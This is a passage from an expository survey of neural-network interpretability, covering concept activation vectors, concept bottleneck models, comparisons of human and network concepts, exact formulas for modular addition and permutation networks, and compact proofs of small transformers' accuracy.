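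Barbiero and colleagues connect concepts to words and pictures by defining a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects are all those that the sentences are true of, and the sentences are all those, from an agreed stock, that are true of every object in the set. Someone who has the concept "red" can therefore go from the word to examples and from the examples back to the word. Translating "red" into Latin as *rubrum* preserves the concept because the objects stay the same, but translating it as *unum* ("one") does not.

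This account of how people share concepts is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the need for an audience. Barbiero and colleagues themselves say that any function is interpretable in principle, given the right translation and user. A mathematician may be the right user for a formula. The argument rules out formulas only if the audience has no special training and little time, which is true of most patients but not of researchers who study networks.

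### How researchers produce the pictures and names

Feature visualisation looks for the image $x$ that maximises

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the response of the chosen unit, $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, for example. The procedure starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Without a penalty it tends to end with something like television static, which excites the unit but means nothing to a person. The penalty makes the result easier to recognise, but it also means that researchers have decided in advance that the result should look natural.

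In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) kept their images natural by using a second network that generates realistic pictures. They generated 100,000 images, selected those with the highest values for the chosen feature, and adjusted these to raise the value further. For text, researchers have usually read examples instead. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which people inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

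All these researchers started with part of a network and looked for its meaning, whereas a researcher looking for a concept activation vector starts with the meaning. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter when a classifier labels a photograph "zebra". Kim and colleagues would collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, then train a probe on one layer to tell them apart. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary between the two groups, pointing to the striped side.

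They would then take photographs of zebras and calculate the fraction for which a small move in the striped direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. The striped pictures produce activations clustered around (5, 6), the random ones around (2, 2), and both clusters are round and equally wide. The boundary is then perpendicular to the line between the two centres, so the concept activation vector points along (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length one. For photograph A below, the zebra score rises at a rate of 2 with the first neuron's activation and at a rate of 1 with the second's. Moving in the striped direction therefore raises the score at a rate of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

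| Zebra photograph | Effect of neuron 1 | Effect of neuron 2 | Effect of the striped direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −1.0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The effect is positive for four photographs out of five, so stripes score 0.8 for "zebra". The score depends only on the sign of each effect, so it would still be 0.8 if the effect for photograph D were −10.

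A meaningless collection of pictures would also produce a direction and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, dots scored high for zebras but failed this check.

Engineers can also build named concepts into a network from the start. The first part of a concept bottleneck model estimates the probability that each concept on a list applies to the input, and the second part computes the answer from those estimates alone. In symbols,

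$$P(Y, C \mid X) = P(Y \mid C)\, P(C \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $C$ the concepts and $Y$ the answer. A model of this kind for eye scans might estimate the probability of small aneurysms and of laser scars, then grade the disease from those numbers. A doctor who saw no scars could correct that estimate and watch the grade change.

The list of concepts limits how accurate such a model can be. Barbiero and colleagues require the concepts to preserve nearly all the information in the input that bears on the answer. The concepts people already have words for may not meet this condition for a given task. If they don't, the model becomes less accurate, or training adds information to the concept estimates beyond what their names describe.

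Sparse autoencoders can produce far more features than people have time to name, so researchers have automated the naming. A language model reads the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. Then a language model given only the description predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new inputs. Researchers compare the predictions with the actual responses, often by calculating a correlation.

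For example, suppose a feature's responses to "banana", "plaintiff", "contract" and "defendant" are 0, 8, 1 and 9. From the description "legal terms", the language model might predict 0, 9, 9 and 9, which gives a correlation of 0.64. From "parties to a lawsuit", it might predict 0, 9, 0 and 9, which gives 0.99. The score rightly favours the narrower description. But it measures how well a language model can predict the responses from the description, so it is useful to people only if they would understand the description in the same way.

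### What people can do with a named concept

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists questions a person might ask about a classifier's output, such as whether the concept "human" mattered to it, or which of several concepts mattered more. Anyone can understand the answers, and can often see when one is absurd, without knowing how the classifier works. For example, when Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers, they found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and that a particular race was relevant to "ping-pong ball". Using only 30 pictures of each concept, they also found that arms mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

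A person who understands a reason can also contest it. Kim and colleagues used doctors' diagnostic concepts to examine a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network relied on the right signs for the most severe grade, but for grade 1 it also gave weight to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. She could say so because she already used that concept. Patients who want to challenge a diagnosis also need reasons they can understand, and legal duties to explain automated decisions exist partly for them.

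Names also help with monitoring. If a feature labelled "nerve agents" became active during a conversation about pesticides, the person on duty would know what to look for. If the feature had only a number, they would first have to find out what it usually responds to. And when researchers report a curve detector in one network, other teams can look for one in theirs.

All of this depends on people drawing the right conclusion from what they see, and they may not. Kim and colleagues trained several networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could recognise the object from either the photograph or the caption. They tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out which each network relied on. They then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, and asked how important the photograph and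 the caption had been. People answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also about as likely to feel very confident in a wrong answer as in a right one.

The scores from concept activation vectors closely matched what the networks had relied on. But the 50 participants saw only saliency maps, so the experiment didn't test whether people do better with named concepts.

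### Whether networks and people have the same concepts

A rule that concepts must be picturable or nameable would leave most of a network's workings unexplained if networks mostly used concepts that people lack. Supporters of the rule can cite research that compares networks with people. Much of this research uses photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. A participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers give every object a value of zero or more on each of several dozen dimensions and adjust the values to best predict people's choices. Each object gets a high value on only a few dimensions, which makes it easier to name a dimension by looking at its highest-scoring objects.

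In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million of these choices from AI models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. The choices yielded 66 dimensions that people could interpret, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". The researchers concluded that the models' concepts weren't identical to human ones but had fundamental similarities.

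Mahner and colleagues examined the match more closely. They used 4.7 million human choices and simulated 20 million from an image classifier called VGG-16, pairing the two photographs with the most similar activations and treating the third as the odd one out. The human choices yielded 68 dimensions and the network's yielded 70. Raters were unsure what kind of property a dimension captured for five of the human dimensions (7 per cent) and six of the network's (9 per cent). This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to name what a network has learned. It also means that a few of the dimensions behind people's own judgements are hard to describe.

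The human and network dimensions matched less closely than their names suggested. People's and the network's overall patterns of similarity between objects correlated at only 0.55, and even the best-matched dimensions reached only 0.80. People relied mainly on what things are, such as food or animals, while the network relied more on what they look like, such as round or green. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. Computer-generated images and heat maps had made the network's dimensions look consistent with their labels, and the researchers noticed the mismatch only when they compared them with the human ones.

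Results from one vision model might not apply to others, so Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models. They measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair among 22,248 photographs, then broke those similarities down into 50 dimensions per model, 8,100 in total. They called a dimension universal if closely matching dimensions appeared in many other models. Online participants then looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and said whether the photographs shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither.

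Participants found neither a common concept nor a similar appearance 78 per cent of the time for the least universal dimensions, but only 4 per cent of the time for the most universal ones. For the most universal dimensions, they found a common concept 80 per cent of the time, with or without a similar appearance. The ratings are somewhat rough, since a typical participant agreed with the majority only 67 per cent of the time, but that is far too little to explain the difference. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 per cent of human choices and the less universal half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. So the universal dimensions are closer to human ones, but they still don't predict people's choices well.

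The researchers suggest that different models converge on dimensions people understand because these dimensions reflect the visual world itself. The finding that neither a model's size nor its accuracy explained how universal its dimensions were supports this. But the task may matter too. Among 25 networks that differed only in the task they had learned, those that classified objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one that removed noise from images had the least universal. The researchers acknowledge that their models are mostly suited to tasks people find useful. All the objects in the photographs also have everyday names, which makes nameable dimensions more likely to turn up.

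The study also contains evidence against relying on picturable concepts alone. The correlation between a dimension's universality and its contribution to how similar a model's activations were for different images was only 0.01, so universal dimensions contributed no more than the others. If researchers kept only the dimensions that people can interpret, they would lose much of what determines which images a model treats as alike. A different method might make some of the remaining dimensions interpretable, since the study's method can't separate features in superposition.

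Language models also seem to differ most from people in some of the properties that are easiest to picture. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that the models failed to recover the features that involve the senses and movement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) likewise found signs that LLaMA3-70B differed from people on visual dimensions.

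Separate names may not fully capture even human concepts. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared image networks that had the same architecture, training pictures and random starting values. Some had learned to assign category labels to scenes, while others had learned from a language model's representations. The second group matched people's similarity judgements better, possibly because fixed labels discard information about how scenes relate to one another.

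All this evidence concerns things people already recognise well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* suggests that features may become less intuitive to people as models surpass human abilities, and studies of everyday objects can't be used to check whether that is happening.

A supporter could reply that engineers should change the networks instead of giving up on familiar concepts. Mahner and colleagues (2026) examined nine models given extra training to match human similarity judgements, and found that the training made the dimensions more universal in eight of them. Concept bottleneck models go further by computing every answer from named concepts. That may be worthwhile for a network that grades eye scans by signs doctors already know, but it would defeat the purpose of a network meant to find signs doctors have missed.

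## The case for concepts given only by a formula

Supporters of purely formal concepts usually start with networks small enough to analyse completely. For some, researchers can write an equation for what the network computes, replace parts of the network with the equation, and check that the answers are still right. Supporters argue that an equation that passes this test explains the concept. On their view, a picture or a word may help people remember the explanation but adds nothing to it.

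### Addition on a clock

The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 + 5 is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, which it soon memorised. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to get the other pairs right.

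By taking the weights apart, Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network converts each number $a$ into $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$, where $p$ is 113 and $k$ is one of a few whole numbers called frequencies. It then combines the values for $a$ and $b$ using identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y ,$$

which give it the cosine and sine of $2\pi k(a+b)/p$. Finally, it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

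$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

and outputs the candidate with the highest score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the right answer this is true at every frequency, so every term is 1. For a wrong answer the terms are smaller, and some are negative.

The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 is small enough to work out in full:

| Candidate $c$ | Term for $k=1$ | Term for $k=2$ | Total |
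|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With the first frequency alone, the right answer leads the runners-up by 1 to 0.62. With both frequencies it leads by 2 to 0.40.

Extra frequencies matter more when $p$ is large. Modulo 113, with a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the next best 0.998, so a little noise could put a wrong answer first. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other candidate scores more than 2.6.

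The evidence that the network uses this formula is unusually strong. The network outputs 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million numbers in all, and a weighted sum of just five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of their variance. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with that sum, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the 5 per cent that the formula leaves out had been making the network slightly worse. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network considerably worse, but removing any other frequency did not.

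One can draw a single frequency as a circle with the 113 numbers spaced around it, and add $b$ by turning the circle through $b$'s angle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the mechanism to philosophers similarly, as rotations in a plane that the network combines. The picture is accurate and makes the formula easier to learn. But the network uses five circles at once, which together take up ten dimensions. A drawing of one circle doesn't show why five pick out the right answer clearly when one barely does. Even with all five drawn side by side, the reader would still need the sum to know how to combine them.

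In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that some networks also place numbers on circles but take the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint moves towards the centre as the points move apart, so a given frequency contributes less for some pairs than for others. In the formula, this appears as an extra factor of $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$ in front of each term. Someone who saw only the circle couldn't tell which mechanism a network was using. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that different training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms.

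Similar frequencies turn up in other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes them in recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how training produces them in two-layer networks that start from random weights.

This example also answers the complaint that a formula explains nothing to anybody, because it meets De Regt and Dieks's criterion of intelligibility. Anyone who understands the sum of cosines can see, without calculating or picturing ten dimensions, that losing a frequency will usually narrow the right answer's lead and so make the network more prone to error.

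### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition might be an unusually easy case, since at least part of it can be drawn. Permutations, or rearrangements, are a harder test. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing any two of these rearrangements in succession is equivalent to doing a single one of the 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements. Each of the 120 was represented by an arbitrary symbol. Given two symbols, the network had to output the symbol for the combined rearrangement.

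They explained the result with matrices, which can turn one list of numbers into another. Each permutation of five objects corresponds to a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones, and carrying out two permutations in turn corresponds to multiplying their matrices. None of these matrices changes a list of five equal numbers, so one can drop that direction and describe every permutation by a four-by-four matrix. An irreducible representation is a set of matrices that can't be reduced any further. Apart from a trivial one that treats all permutations alike, the permutations of five objects have six irreducible representations: one has 1 dimension, two have 4, two have 5 and one has 6. The one-dimensional representation gives each permutation a sign, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

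According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for its two inputs, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and tr, the trace, adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, $c^{-1}$ undoes $ab$ completely and the trace is as large as it can be. Modular addition is a special case of this formula. Its matrices are rotations of a plane, and the trace works out as $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, so one formula covers both tasks.

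For the most common four-dimensional representation, the score is one less than the number of objects that are in the same place in the candidate and the right answer. The right answer scores 4, and a candidate with two objects swapped scores 2.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign and this four-dimensional representation together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. When they removed the part of the hidden layer that encoded the product of the four-by-four matrices, the loss rose from about $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55. Other networks learned other representations. Over 50 training runs, the first two representations were the most common, the remaining four- and five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared.

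In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network but found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values.

Their explanation is easiest to follow for a neuron that helps to test whether two rearrangements together move the object in place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves that object to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in a certain place to place 5. If those two places are the same, the object that started in place 1 ends up in place 5. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracts the number for the second rearrangement from the number for the first. The result is zero if the places match, and positive or negative otherwise.

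The ReLU removes the negative results, so this neuron responds to only half of the mismatches. The network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to respond to the other half. A subgroup is a set of permutations that contains every combination of its own members, and a coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. For example, all the permutations that move the object in place 1 to place 5 form a coset. On this account, the network identifies the answer by ruling out the cosets that don't contain it.

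Stander and colleagues checked 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six. Over 99 per cent of the neurons showed some degree of this pattern, and removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks. They also tested a further prediction. If each neuron loses half of its information to the ReLU, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4, should help. The matrix account gave no reason to expect an improvement. When they made the change without retraining, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

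Both groups could find support for their accounts partly because the two accounts predict similar outputs. Stander and colleagues argue that a candidate's score reflects how many cosets it shares with the right answer. For cosets like the one in the example, this is the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place, which equals the four-dimensional trace plus one. The accounts differ over how the hidden layer produces the scores, so the scores alone can't show which account is right.

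Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that each research group had correctly described a property of individual neurons, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. According to Wu and colleagues, the network uses five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, and each permutation's four-by-four matrix rearranges these arrows. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows has at least one neuron, and the pairs' contributions add up to a score that depends only on how the candidate answer differs from the right one. A network that followed this account exactly would treat all 14,400 pairs of inputs the same way, so if it answered one correctly, it would answer them all correctly.

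This account also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other, which was a puzzle in the earlier work. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs at least five arrows, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

To compare the accounts, they calculated the minimum accuracy each could guarantee for 100 trained networks, allowing for every way in which the real weights departed from the account. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks, but nothing for about half. In many of these failures, they found a definite departure from their account, such as missing pairs of arrows. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe and found effects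 in the same direction, so those interventions are weaker evidence for the coset account than they first appear.

So an exact account can still be incomplete, even when experiments seem to confirm it. But because all three accounts were exact, researchers could see where they differed and what each left out. If both earlier groups had just labelled the neurons "permutation neurons", they would have agreed but learned less.

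Wu and colleagues do include pictures. For networks that rearrange four objects, the arrows need only three dimensions, and those extracted from a trained network point to the corners of a tetrahedron. For five objects the arrows need four dimensions, which they acknowledge are harder to visualise. The claim about five objects rests on the formula and the calculations, though the tetrahedron is a useful analogy.

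The coset account only partly supports the view that concepts can be described in words. Some of the neurons help to answer an everyday question, such as "Does the object in place 1 end up in place 5?" Other neurons follow a subgroup of 20 permutations that has no such description. If the places are renumbered from 0 to 4, these are the permutations that move place $x$ to place $ax+b$ modulo 5, where $a$ is not zero.

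### Predicting a shape before finding it

In the cases so far, researchers examined a trained network and then worked out the formula. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues started with a formula and used it to predict what they would find. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move.

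Someone who knows how the process works, but not which state it is in, can keep a probability for each state and revise it after every symbol. If $\eta$ is the list of probabilities and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the chance of each move that emits the symbol $x$, the new list is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of one third. If the first symbol is a 1, the process can't have been about to emit its fixed 0. The state that always emits a 1 is now twice as likely to have produced the symbol as the state that emits a random digit. The observer therefore gives a probability of two thirds to a random digit coming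 next and one third to a 0. If the next symbol is also a 1, it must have been the random digit, so the one after it will be a 0.

Because three probabilities must add up to 1, they can be treated as a point in a triangle. For one of the processes Shai and colleagues used, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They predicted that a transformer trained on that process would contain the same fractal. When they fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations, each a list of 64 numbers, to the triangle, the mapped points formed the fractal.

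Fitting a map to a desired shape can produce a misleading picture, so the researchers fitted theirs on 20 per cent of the data and found that it also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The claim depends on these checks, while the picture mainly helps people see what the network has learned.

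The second process they tested emits two random digits and then a third that shows whether the first two differ. It has five hidden states, so an observer's probabilities for those states form points in four dimensions, which the published figure flattens to two. The distances between points in the ideal pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the corresponding distances in the transformer, while distances based only on predictions of the next symbol accounted for 31 per cent. So the transformer represents differences that don't affect the next symbol but will affect later ones. The main evidence for this is numerical, because a reader couldn't confirm it by looking at the flattened figure.

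Shai and colleagues showed that the information is present, but didn't test whether the network updates it using anything like the formula. They also used only processes with three to five hidden states. For natural language, they expect the probabilities to need more dimensions than a network has, so the network would have to compress them.

### Formulas inside language models

Language models learn from ordinary text and must handle arithmetic among many other tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three of them, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add whole numbers from 0 to 99. These models are small and old by current standards, and two of them got about a fifth of the sums wrong.

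The researchers proposed that the activation for a number $a$ is approximately a mixture of nine functions: $a$ itself, plus the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models then add two numbers much as the modular addition network does, by combining angles. For example, on the circle with period 10, 27 is at seven tenths of a turn and 15 is at half a turn. Together they make one full turn and two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. The circle with period 100 and the linear component $a$ help determine that the answer is 42 rather than 32 or 52.

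Kantamneni and Tegmark call this structure a helix, because a circle combined with a line traces a spiral like a coiled spring. But the full structure has four circles and needs more dimensions than anyone can draw, so their figures show each circle and the line separately.

To test the formula, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, such as 31 + 15 instead of 27 + 15. Partway through the calculation, they replaced the activation for 31 with the one their formula gives for 27, then measured how much the score for 42 rose. Averaged over many sums, and at the layer where each method worked best, the model's actual activation for the correct number raised the score for the right answer by 8.34, and the formula raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary with as many components as the formula raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random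 order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

The formula did worse than the statistical summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that these tasks may use structure that the helix misses. They cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who claim that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in specific neurons rather than with one definite algorithm. For addition, the evidence from replacing activations still supports the helix as a description of how numbers are stored, even if parts of the calculation turn out to rely on such rules of thumb.

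In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic had released for general use. They studied how the model places line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, so the length of a line isn't given to it directly. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens and calculate whether the next word will fit.

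The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curved surface or line in a space of few dimensions. Families of sparse features each cover part of the curve, and the researchers compare them to place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then "twist" the curves so that the model can estimate how much room is left. Finally, the model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a flat boundary in the activation space can separate cases where it should break the line from cases where it should not.

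"Characters so far on this line" is a good name for what the curve represents, but explaining how the model compares that number with the width of the page requires the geometry. A drawing can show the counts in order along the curve, but Gurnee and colleagues rely on interventions in the activations to show that the model uses the curve. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, which they call visual illusions. They conclude that researchers should combine features with geometry, and the line-breaking case supports this better than it supports using formulas alone.

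### Whether known mathematics makes the cases too easy

Critics can object that the most exact results come from toy tasks whose mathematics people already understood. Barez and colleagues classify the work on modular arithmetic as research on toy models. Stander and colleagues say they found their project difficult even though they could test every possible input, the network was small, and mathematicians had studied permutations thoroughly. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic because not all of them have a known analytical algorithm. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models would require automation.

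However, knowing the mathematics of a task is different from knowing how a network does it. To add two numbers modulo 113, a person adds them normally and subtracts 113 if the result is too large. Nobody programmed the network to use cosines, and unexpected periodic patterns in its weights were among the first signs that it did. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the algorithm they proposed for permutations. All three groups that studied the permutation networks had the theory of permutations available, but they still reached different conclusions.

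A narrower form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that researchers could recognise these formulas only because they already knew the mathematics. Shai and colleagues could look for a fractal because they had designed the process that generated the data, and they say that working out the ideal probabilities becomes impractical as processes grow. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 in their helix partly because people count in tens. If a network relied on mathematics that nobody had developed, these methods might not reveal it.

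The formulas also account for less as the tasks become more realistic. Replacing the modular addition network's output with five cosines improved it. The helix recovers most of the effect of GPT-J's real activations when the model adds, but less when it multiplies. For many concepts people most want to understand in a language model, such as refusal, nobody has a comparably short formula. Researchers can still specify such a concept as a direction in the activations, but that description is formal without being intelligible, like the full list of InceptionV1's weights.

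## Explanations written for a checker, not a reader

Some researchers accept a mathematical object as an explanation even if no reader can understand it and nobody ever reads it, as long as it supports a conclusion about the network that a person or a program can check. For them, a list of a million numbers would be good enough if a program could use it to show that the network is right at least 95 per cent of the time. This view goes further than accepting a sum of cosines as an explanation of modular addition, because anyone with school trigonometry can follow that sum.

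The view is attractive partly because large networks contain far more than anyone could read, and partly because people misjudge their own understanding, like the participants who drew confident but wrong conclusions from saliency maps.

### Proving how often a small network is right

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of models into guarantees about their performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer started from different random values, and on average they got 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs right.

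They then worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head divides its attention among the four numbers and copies each in proportion to its share. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 41, 40, 17 and 5, the head therefore gives 41 about 77 per cent of its attention and 40 nearly all the rest. 41 still gets 53 per cent when the other three numbers are all 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but the largest number is that small in only one input in 7,000.

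Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the network's weights with a general argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the real accuracy. A mathematician can read the argument, but nobody reads the record of the program's run, which contains millions of arithmetic operations. The researchers measured a proof's length by counting these operations.

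The simplest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy and needs no knowledge of the mechanism, but it is extremely long. A shorter proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Gross and colleagues showed that, in networks of this design, correct answers on these simpler inputs guarantee correct answers on the rest. To cover the input 12, 30, 50 and 20, the program checks combinations of 50, 20 and 12, then of 50, 20 and 30, but does not need to check 12 and 30 together.

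Even shorter proofs use the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little attention. The program can then assume the worst case for all of them at once instead of going through them one by one.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
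| Treats much smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Treats them together, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers you would still need to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Running the network on every input requires no such assumptions, so it leaves one number for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 17 million inputs. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained, so they required more knowledge of the mechanism. But they also gave weaker guarantees, because the researchers' knowledge was incomplete.

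The averaging step shows how knowledge can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two quantities that both depend on the same input number. When that number is low, the first quantity is 0 and the second is 10. When it is high, these values are swapped. The lead is always 10, but a program that minimizes each quantity separately can guarantee only 0, because it combines two cases that never occur together. If researchers know that the second quantity depends mainly on this input number, they can add its average for each value of the number to the first quantity before looking for minimums. In this example, that gives the correct guarantee of 10. In the real networks, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

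The guarantees also depended on how faithful the explanation was. Many of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly true of all the networks, and the guarantees tended to be higher for the networks where it was closer to true. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption held accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees.

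*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found the explanation. Wu and colleagues used this method to compare the rival accounts of networks that combine permutations.

Running a model on every input gives the best guarantee about its behavior but doesn't explain how the model works. So an explanation has to do more than support a conclusion that someone can check. Those who defend explanations that no one reads must also require the proof to be short, because a short proof has to use facts about the mechanism.

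A low guarantee is also hard to interpret. If engineers retrained a network and its guaranteed accuracy fell from 95 to 30 per cent, the network might have become worse, or it might have learned an equally good mechanism that the proof doesn't cover. Testing it on examples could show which, but someone would have to look inside the network to find the new mechanism.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

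In a proof, researchers have to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes its worst possible value. Suppose an explanation ignores 64 errors, each of size 1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum will typically be about 8, because most of them cancel. But unless the researchers can prove that the errors cancel, they must allow for a sum of 64.

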